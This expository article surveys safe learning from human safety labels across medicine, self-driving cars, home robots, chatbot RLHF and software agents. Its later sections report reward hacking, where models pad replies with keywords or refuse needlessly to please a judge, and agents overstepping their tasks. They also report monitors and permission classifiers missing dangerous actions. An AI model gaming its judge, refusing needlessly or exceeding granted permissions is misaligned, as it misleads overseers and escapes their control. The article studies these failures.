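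In the simulated ward, the doctors' answers also varied with their seniority and with what the nurse said. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent, so a form that allowed only "safe" or "unsafe" would have hidden a lot of doubt. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse argued for it. Cases in the companion study averaged 5.4 minutes each, nearly three times what the specialist budget allowed for a query.

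### What exploration would mean for patients

Even with a perfect oracle, SABRE would be hard to justify in a hospital because it ignores the real reward while it explores. In its small test, it did so for 5,500 of the 7,000 episodes. A cleaning robot that explored this way might leave a floor dusty. If each episode were a patient, thousands of people would receive treatment that the oracle had labeled safe but that was not chosen to improve their health.

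The oracle could also label inadequate treatment "unsafe". The agent would then have to treat every patient properly from the start, and its fallback policy would have to be good medical care in every state. That would leave little room for exploration, and doctors would have to agree on what good care is, which they don't for sepsis. Yan and colleagues consider it strictly prohibited to experiment with treatments on patients to train an agent.

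Clinicians could still use the labelling part of the method without the exploration. They could label doubtful doses for states already in hospital records, and a program could then restrict a policy to doses that every rule consistent with those labels classifies as safe. The policy would learn only about situations that other patients had been in. A doctor would have to approve each dose, because the records might omit what makes it dangerous.

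## Autonomous transport

A collision is much easier to recognise than a harmful dose of fluid, so driving might seem better suited to safe-or-unsafe labels than medicine. But the safety of a driving action depends on what other road users do next, and a moving car may need the answer within a fraction of a second. Four kinds of oracle are available, and they judge actions at different times:

| Oracle | When it judges an action | What it can see | What it can miss |
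|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver who can take over | Usually once the action has begun | The road and the car's movement | The car's plan, and dangers during a lapse of attention |
| Reviewer of recorded scenes | After the drive | Everything the sensors recorded | How others would have reacted to a different action |
| Formal rule checker | Before the action | Measured positions and speeds | Anything the sensors or the rules leave out |
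| Simulator that reports collisions | After the simulated action | The exact state of the simulated road | Behaviour that the simulation doesn't include |

A reviewer who labels several possible actions for the same moment in a recording comes closest to the oracle SABRE needs. But the recording shows only what happened after the action the car took. If the car waited at a junction while a cyclist passed, the reviewer has to guess whether the cyclist would have braked if the car had pulled out.

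A simulator can try different actions, but its results depend on how well it models other road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that a simulator that correctly predicts one policy's accident rate may still be wrong about another's. A new policy might, once in 100 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident, and the simulator may not include their reaction. This matters for reinforcement learning because every update produces a new policy.

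A safety driver can also judge a predicted path before the car follows it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that shows the supervisor of a simulated car the path it would follow if it kept repeating its current action. The supervisor takes over if that path leads to a crash or off the road. The method then assumes that the supervisor would object to the same action in each of the next few predicted states, so one takeover provides several training examples. Looking further ahead covers more dangerous states, but the supervisor's correction is less likely to suit those states.

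### Takeovers as safety labels

It is tempting to treat every takeover as an "unsafe" label and everything else as "safe". Both halves of this rule are unreliable.

Drivers take over from automated cars for reasons other than danger. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the raw logs, 35.8 per cent of takeovers involved navigation, such as the car missing an instructed right turn, 33.5 per cent involved lane changes, and 22.3 per cent involved obstacle avoidance. A missed turn is often only an inconvenience, and drivers sometimes intervene even when the car's plan is reasonable.

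Even a necessary takeover may come well after the mistake. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and reconstructed some of them in a simulator. The method searches the recording for the first moment when another road user did something very unlikely given the policy's past experience. It then starts retraining from that moment, for example when a pedestrian who seemed about to give way sped up instead.

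The retrained policy passed 82 per cent of tests in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, compared with 55 per cent for a policy trained on plain replays of the recordings. When another vehicle cut in, the pass rates were 81 and 58 per cent. Starting from the moment of the takeover barely improved the policy. Starting from a random moment made it too cautious, and it got stuck in 39 per cent of the pedestrian and cyclist tests.

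If nobody behaved unusually, DRARL classifies the takeover as casual and discards it. This rule correctly identified 92.5 per cent of 2,400 test cases, but those were frames of normal driving that the researchers treated as casual takeovers. The test therefore doesn't show how often real drivers intervene unnecessarily. The rule could also discard a takeover prompted by a serious mistake that the car made in ordinary traffic.

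The absence of a takeover does not prove that the car drove safely, since another motorist may have braked to avoid a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car can cover many miles on quiet roads without a takeover and still be unsafe in heavy traffic.

Ren and colleagues try to correct for late and unnecessary takeovers. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they generate alternatives to the recorded path. Some start the driver's correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, and others vary the car's own plans. A neural network scores the alternatives, and the best one replaces the recorded path only if it scores clearly higher. The driving model then learns from whichever path is kept.

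The model was trained on 11,162 takeovers and tested on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. Its success rate rose from 70.87 per cent to 81.60 per cent, while imitating the recordings directly raised it only to 75.30 per cent. Other traffic in these scenes followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so the test could not show how people would react to the car's new behaviour.

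### How a rule checker calculates a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It formalises five common-sense principles: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not assume right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive safely.

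The simplest rule concerns two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind accelerates until its driver or computer responds and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

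Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time and then brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

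Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. As an illustration, let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². The smallest safe gap is then

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

The safety margin is the actual gap minus this distance. With a gap of 41 metres, the margin is 0.6 metres and the answer is "safe", but with a gap of 40 metres, the margin is −0.4 metres and the answer is "unsafe".

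This answer describes a situation, and a second rule uses it to judge actions. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has until the end of the response time to react. It must then brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Continuing at the same speed after the response time would therefore be a violation even if no collision followed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows these rules will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. The rule provides a form of long-term safety because it requires the car to respond while it can still stop. For a stationary obstacle, with no response time and braking of 8 m/s², the formula gives the same 48 metres as the brick-wall example.

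#### What the distance rule leaves out

The result depends on assumptions about other cars. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the smallest safe gap would rise to 45.4 metres, and the 41-metre gap would become unsafe. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the smallest safe gap to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that such caution would disrupt traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

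The rule also depends on accurate measurements, because it cannot make the car keep its distance from a pedestrian the sensors missed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that RSS describes each car's position relative to its lane, which simplifies the mathematics by leaving out the shape of the road.

A more basic limitation is that no rule can prevent every collision. A car surrounded by traffic can't stop another driver from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that avoiding such situations would mean staying in the car park. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car doesn't cause an accident. SABRE's guarantee that every action is safe would need a similar definition of "safe" on a busy road.

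Human labels would be most useful for dangers that the distance rule omits, such as a child who is looking at a ball instead of the road.

### Learning with a human copilot

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car with a person at a steering wheel who could take over at any time. Their algorithm, HACO, receives no reward from the environment. It learns to prefer the person's actions to the ones they replaced, to explore where the person doesn't intervene, and to need fewer takeovers.

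The obvious way to reduce takeovers is to give each one the same penalty. With that penalty, the car learned not to move at all and completed none of its test drives. Li, Peng and Zhou suggest that late takeovers had penalised correct actions. HACO instead compares the agent's action $a_n$ with the human's action $a_h$ at the start of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n^\top a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

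The cost is 0 when the person's action and the car's point in the same direction, and 2 when they are opposites. It is therefore 0 if the person takes over late and brakes hard when the car has already begun to brake gently in a straight line. Without the cost, however, the car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, where the person would have to take over.

HACO trained for about 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The finished policy reached its destination in 83 per cent of tests on new roads. HACO had 30 safety violations during training, compared with about 2,770 for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a similar success rate. These violations were collisions with vehicles or obstacles, so even with a person constantly supervising, the car crashed once every 100 seconds on average. HACO also drove timidly, because people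 usually slowed the car down when they took over.

Later systems changed the human's role. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent decides when to ask for help, although the experiments used trained neural networks instead of human experts. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people still take over with a steering wheel in a simulator, but the car can switch between a policy learned from them and one it learned on its own.

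*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) moved this kind of training to a real vehicle. Its algorithm, H-DSAC, gives the human's action a value of 1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. It estimates values for states in which nobody intervened from the states that followed, so an uninterrupted action doesn't automatically count as safe.

The vehicle began with an untrained policy on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. A person could take over at any time. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or about 2.8 hours, although the paper gives the duration as approximately two hours. The vehicle behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps, and takeovers were frequent. Takeovers became more frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle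 could complete the route without help. The paper does not report how many safety violations occurred on the road.

#### Replacing the copilot with a filter

Several of the same researchers later replaced the human guard with software. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR-Flow, which predicts where each proposed action would take the vehicle and corrects any action that would break its safety conditions. One condition limits how quickly the vehicle may use up its spare clearance from an obstacle. If the limit is 10 per cent per step, a vehicle with 2 metres to spare must still have at least 1.8 metres at the next step.

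The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter predicts the vehicle's movement. In this example, a prediction error of up to 1 centimetre per step could eventually take the vehicle as much as 10 centimetres past the limit. The guarantee also applies only at control steps, not between them, and assumes that the filter can always find a safe correction.

SOAR-Flow learns from the filter's corrections and predicts how many further corrections an action will lead to, so the policy gradually relies less on the filter. In simulation, the share of actions that needed correction fell from 3.33 per cent before this training to 0.72 per cent afterwards. The finished policy was tested with the filter off.

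| System | Setting | Training steps | Protection during training | Safety violations in training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Simulator | 30,000 | Person, who drove 8,316 steps | 30 | 83% |
| H-DSAC | Simulator | 50,000 | Person, who drove about 14,800 steps | 32 | 83% |
| H-DSAC | Campus roads | 100,000 | Person ready to take over | Not reported | Completed its training route; no rate reported |
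| SOAR-Flow | Simulator | 1,000,000 | Automatic filter | Average cost of 0.18 | 100% |
| SOAR-Flow | Real ground vehicle | Not reported | Automatic filter | Not reported | 95–100%, depending on the task |

The scores are not directly comparable, because the systems started from different policies and drove on different sets of roads. SOAR-Flow also learned from recorded driving before this training began.

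On a real cornering task that SOAR-Flow had not practised, its policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. A fixed controller with the same kind of filter succeeded in 17, and in one recorded failure it hit the second of two obstacles. The two-run difference could be due to chance, but the collision shows that checking every action is not enough to prevent collisions if the filter's assumptions don't hold.

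### When a controlled stop is a hazard

A car's nearest equivalent to the cleaning robot's fallback is a controlled stop. This is a good choice when the car can pull out of traffic into a space nobody else needs. A car that stops in a motorway lane, just beyond a bend, or in front of an ambulance becomes an obstacle.

The manoeuvre can also be dangerous before the car has stopped. Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes one second to react before braking at 4 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 4 m/s², 20 metres is enough. But gentler braking doubles the robotaxi's own stopping distance from 25 to 50 metres, which may be too far if there is something in front of it. How hard the robotaxi should brake therefore depends on the traffic both ahead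 and behind.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how police responding to a shooting had to move a stationary robotaxi. An officer got into the car after about 30 seconds. He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with the operator, Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, but even a short delay can matter in an emergency.

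The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour for a short distance to get it out of a traffic lane. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had never used this procedure outside training.

Public information about stops is limited. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo said it had claimed confidentiality for certain data on stopped vehicles in January 2026 but had since decided to disclose them. It still claimed confidentiality for similar data in its quarterly reports.

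A fallback that first finds a safe place to stop would avoid many of these problems, but it would have to change lanes and make decisions about other traffic. On a busy road, the fallback policy that SABRE needs would therefore already have to be able to drive well.

### Remote staff who advise the car

A car without a safety driver can ask a person elsewhere for help. In Waymo's system, the car describes an unusual situation, and a member of staff provides more information about it (Waymo, 2024). The car remains in control while it waits, and it decides how to use the answer. In its 2026 letter, Waymo said that remote staff do not steer or drive its cars.

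Waymo's remote staff advise the car, which makes the real-time decisions itself. The staff can't serve as a shield, because the car doesn't need their approval before each action. Their answers also aren't necessarily safety labels. For example, telling the car which lane is open helps it plan a route, but the car still has to determine whether it can enter that lane safely.

The staffing levels also rule out continuous supervision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. That may be enough when requests for help are rare and unrelated. But if an event such as a power cut caused a tenth of the fleet to send requests at once, each person would have to handle more than four vehicles.

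Other companies give remote staff more control. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies in 2026, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that only Tesla said its operators could control the vehicle. Remote staff at the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide can also drive the cars, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Remote driving lets a person rescue a stranded car, but connection delays add to their reaction time.

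### Learning from vehicles already in use

Most published methods for improving deployed vehicles collect recordings from the vehicles and train the driving model elsewhere. Ren and colleagues did this with recordings of takeovers in production cars. They trained the model to follow corrected paths instead of having it learn by trial and error, and they tested the new version only in reconstructed scenes. They suggest that manufacturers could send such improvements to customers' cars as software updates.

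Reinforcement learning can be part of the offline stage. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) collects expert takeovers, reconstructs the scenes and lets the policy learn in them by trial and error. The paper warns that trial and error on real roads would carry high safety risks. For autonomous buses, *DTCCL* (2025) uses takeovers to update the planning software through a cloud system without human supervision, and reports a 48.6 per cent improvement in overall planning performance over direct retraining. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns from imperfect human demonstrations in a simulator and then transfers the policy to a real vehicle.

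The Tianjin experiment documents live exploration among real traffic, but on campus roads and with a person ready to take over. It doesn't show that any company trains passenger vehicles this way on public roads. The published studies of production cars and robotaxis describe offline training, though companies may not disclose everything they do.

Live learning would also make it harder to show that a vehicle is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. They estimate that showing a car to be a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles of driving. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, its fleet would need more than 140 years to cover that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that any change to the planning software would restart the count, and a policy that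 learns while driving changes all the time.

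## Assistive robots and software assistants

In a home, much of what makes a robot's action dangerous depends on the person it is helping, whereas traffic can use one set of safety rules because almost everyone agrees on what counts as a crash. A robot can safely hand a full mug of tea to most people, but not to someone whose hands shake. The designer cannot know in advance whether a user's hands shake, and an outside expert might not see it in the camera images. In such cases, the user is the best safety oracle available, and sometimes the only one.

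Two people who share a robot may need opposite labels for the same action, for example if only one of them has a tremor. As with insulin sensitivity, the robot's state has to include this difference, or no candidate rule will fit both people's labels. Some actions affect both of them, such as leaving a chair in a dark hallway, and they have to agree on whose label counts. Users can also be wrong about their own safety. Someone with dementia may see no danger in a hot stove, so a carer would have to overrule some of their labels.

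### When standing still is dangerous

Standing still is a good fallback for a robot that is crossing a room or reaching for an empty cup, but not for one that is holding a person or something dangerous. A robot that freezes while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair leaves the patient suspended. One that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may leave the oil within a child's reach.

The fallback then has to be an action, such as lowering the load onto a nearby stable surface. The lift is therefore safe only if the robot could lower the load onto such a surface from every point along the way.

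### Seven minutes of supervision

Simpler robots can learn from a supervisor very quickly. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot to travel along a corridor without hitting anything, and trained both it and a four-legged robot to follow a person. The robots began with untrained policies and received no reward. A supervisor with a joystick took over when a robot was about to make a mistake. As in H-DSAC, the campus driving experiment, the method teaches the robot to prefer the supervisor's actions to the ones they replaced. It also trains the robot to imitate the supervisor.

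Each task took 2,000 actions at five a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. The researchers then tested the delivery robot 20 times on each part of the corridor task and compared it with a robot that had only imitated a similar amount of human driving:

| Corridor test | Learned from takeovers | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 100% | 25% |
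| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

The robot failed if it collided or got stuck, and the results don't separate the two. Even 20 successful emergency stops in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Peng and colleagues also don't report how many collisions happened during training. The experiment shows that this kind of teaching takes little time, but not how safe it is for the people in the corridor.

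### Robots that follow instructions

Newer robots accept instructions in ordinary language through *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written request into movements. Researchers usually score these models by whether they finish the task, which can miss harm done along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also checks simulated runs against safety conditions, such as limits on contact force and on disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies succeeded at more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke at least one condition.

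Safety training reduces such violations but does not eliminate them. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a safety critic to distinguish states where the robot can safely pursue its task from states where it should focus on recovering. Across five benchmarks, its total safety cost was on average 57 per cent lower than that of an earlier method, SafeVLA, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. A vision-language model scores individual steps against a written rubric, so people don't have to label them. However, the scores don't account for a particular user's tremor unless someone includes it in the rubric.

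*SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the robot in a video world model, which predicts future camera images and the safety costs of the robot's actions. As with ReQueST, the robot can then make many of its mistakes in the model rather than in the real world.

### How a harm label trains a chatbot

For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference can mix judgments about helpfulness and harm, which conflict when a user asks for help with a crime because a more helpful reply does more harm.

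In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. $C$ gives more harmful replies a higher number.

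Rankings alone don't show where harm begins. The cost model converts the difference between two costs into the probability that people will consider the first reply more harmful, using $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Costs of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88 per cent, but so do costs of −1 and −3. The safety label settles which pair is right. Dai and colleagues treat it as a comparison with an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. If people ranked reply $y_w$ as more harmful than $y_l$, the cost model's training loss is

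$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term uses the ranking, and the other two push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. If both replies are safe, costs of −1 and −3 therefore fit the labels better than 3 and 1.

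The chatbot then learns to maximise its average reward while meeting a limit on its average cost:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The designer can make the limit stricter by raising $d$. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for cost, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the chatbot meets the limit.

Dai and colleagues first required every reply to have a cost of at most zero, but this was hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. Safe replies have negative costs, which can offset the costs of harmful ones, a problem that the usual constrained Markov decision process avoids. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets the limit when $d$ is zero.

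After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small language model, the share of its replies to the test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed penalties for harm instead of an adjustable multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. Crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.53 per cent of the time, so the labels were uncertain.

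### What later work changed

Later researchers disagree about how to use the safety label. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings can outweigh it. Five replies to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons, so a safe reply can get a positive cost just because the others are safer. In one example, the *Safe RLHF* cost model classified advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on labels alone, and human evaluators preferred their chatbot's replies in about 60 per cent of comparisons. But Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost model, and it reduced harm much less than their version that combined labels with rankings. The two methods differ in their training data and penalties, so the results don't settle whether rankings help.

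SafeDPO, a method described in *BSO* (2026), needs no cost model. If people preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the preference. It then trains the policy directly, as PRESA does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained chatbot unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot generates its reply.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. They set aside some prompts, have the trained chatbot answer them, and calculate an upper confidence limit on its average cost:

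$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of $m$ replies, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the confidence required. If the upper limit is above the permitted cost, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 2 and the permitted cost is zero. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is about −0.035 with 400 replies, so the chatbot passes, but about 0.13 with 100 replies, so it fails.

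This test controls the average *learned* cost, which may differ from actual harm. The difference may be larger here than in *Safe RLHF*, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings, without labels that would tie a cost of zero to what people consider safe.

The multiplier also causes problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that many convergence guarantees apply to an average over training, but developers deploy the last version. Pandit and colleagues instead use a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. If rewards range from 0 to 10, a penalty weight of 100 keeps the average cost within 0.1 of the limit when it goes over, provided training finds the best possible policy.

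A biased judge can defeat the multiplier altogether, as Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows for a model that answers questions about images. Han allowed harmful replies to at most 10 per cent of harmful requests and refusals of at most 10 per cent of harmless ones. The multiplier for each limit responds to the rate that the judge reports. If the judge overstates the true rate by $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, training settles at a true rate of

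$$\varepsilon - b$$

Han's judge overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the training target amounted to a true refusal rate of −6 per cent, which is impossible. The penalty for refusing therefore kept growing, even though the model refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests, and the growing penalty worked against the limit on harm. About 200 labelled replies for each question the judge answered were enough to reduce the bias to around one percentage point.

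Han also found that a common training method cancelled the multiplier by rescaling the scores. After both problems were fixed, 4.8 per cent of replies to 1,037 adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent after standard training and 7.6 per cent with the biased judge.

### How far the comparison with SABRE goes

A chatbot has something close to the fallback policy that SABRE needs, because it can decline or ask a question in any conversation. Doing so usually has little downside, but it can cause harm when someone needs an answer, such as what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. A person can also judge a draft reply before anyone acts on it, just as SABRE's oracle judges actions that the agent hasn't taken.

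That second similarity removes much of the need for SABRE. A robot that tries an unsafe action may hurt someone, but a chatbot in training can write thousands of dangerous drafts that never leave the developer's computers. The developer can label and penalise them, then release only the finished model. Nobody is at risk during training except the people who have to read the drafts, so the methods above don't try to prevent unsafe drafts.

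SABRE's guarantee would also be hard to obtain for text. Its bound on the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the number of possible replies is practically unlimited. No known simple class of rules is sure to contain the true boundary between safe and harmful text. The *Safe RLHF* methods therefore aim for a low average harm score rather than a guarantee that every reply is safe.

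A software agent is more like a robot when it can delete files, send mail or spend money. A developer can still train it with a fake inbox and a fake bank account, but once deployed, its mistakes have real consequences.

### Approving an action before it runs

Many agents pause before a potentially unsafe action and ask the user to allow or refuse it. The user acts as a binary safety oracle in real time. Unlike a moving car, the agent can wait for an answer, so the user's reaction time matters less than the number of questions the agent asks.

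*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that users may face hundreds of prompts in a session. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports it analysed, and in 80 the agent's actions had been running on automatic approval. Three experiments measured how well people answer:

| Experiment | Who decided | Unsafe or unauthorised actions stopped | Typical time per decision |
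|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers who also saw the consequences | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds |
| Yan | Lay users who approved every action | 59.6% | About 8 seconds |
| Anthropic | Paid professional testers | 13.6% | Not reported |

The rates are not directly comparable because the people and the actions differed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user can't see the problem from an ordinary prompt because the recipient and the file name both look fine.

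The better prompt repeated the user's original instruction and stated what the file contained. It doubled the decision time and raised the workload score from 27.3 to 43.0. Most of the benefit came from having the information. A plain log of the same facts stopped 67.5 per cent of unsafe actions, and the difference between the log and the prompt could be due to chance.

Users might avoid repeated questions by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, and their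 rules and answers together stopped only 39.6 per cent of unauthorised actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other users is not fully randomised.

Fatigue makes human safety feedback less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Early in a session, they stopped about 17 per cent of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts, only about 5 per cent. The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than real users.

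SABRE's theory assumes that the oracle is equally reliable however often the agent asks. If people become less reliable with each question, asking fewer questions improves safety as well as saving money. A system that learned from everyday approvals would also learn from mistaken "safe" labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than what users want.

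Anthropic now has a classifier make most of these decisions, and it stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with two checks. A fast first check blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second check reviewed whatever the first had blocked. Together they blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. The 17 per cent figure comes from just 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to consult a person.

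### Learning to satisfy the judge

A learned judge can also supply the reward during training. A serious objection is that reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a high score, so if the judge passes some harmful replies, the chatbot may learn to produce more of them. Its scores would then improve without it becoming any safer.

In the experiments behind *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser found that a judge favoured certain keywords, so it rewrote the agent's instructions to pad every explanation with them. The judge agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the examples used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set. A chatbot can also satisfy a safety judge by refusing requests needlessly, which *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts as gaming the reward.

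*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection directly. Jev is a commercial judge that estimates how likely a reply is to be harmful. Before the researchers trained any models with it, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. They then used Jev to train small language models, and used a second model to look for harmful replies that Jev was confidently passing.

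The result depended on the form of the reward. When the reward was 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful", the share of such replies rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that the reply was safe, the share fell in all 11 runs, though not all of the falls were statistically significant. In the main run it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent. This may be because the method learns by comparing eight replies to the same prompt. With the binary reward, all eight received the same score for 92 per cent of harmful prompts, so the model learned nothing from those prompts.

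HarmBench, a standard safety test made up of harmful requests, would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on binary rewards complied with these requests about 16 per cent of the time, down from 29 per cent before training.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another model measured it. When two human annotators checked a sample of the suspicious replies from two of the probability runs, they judged only 13.3 per cent harmful and often disagreed with each other. However, other AI judges may miss most of the real mistakes. People identified ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, and the strongest AI judges tested caught at most one of them.

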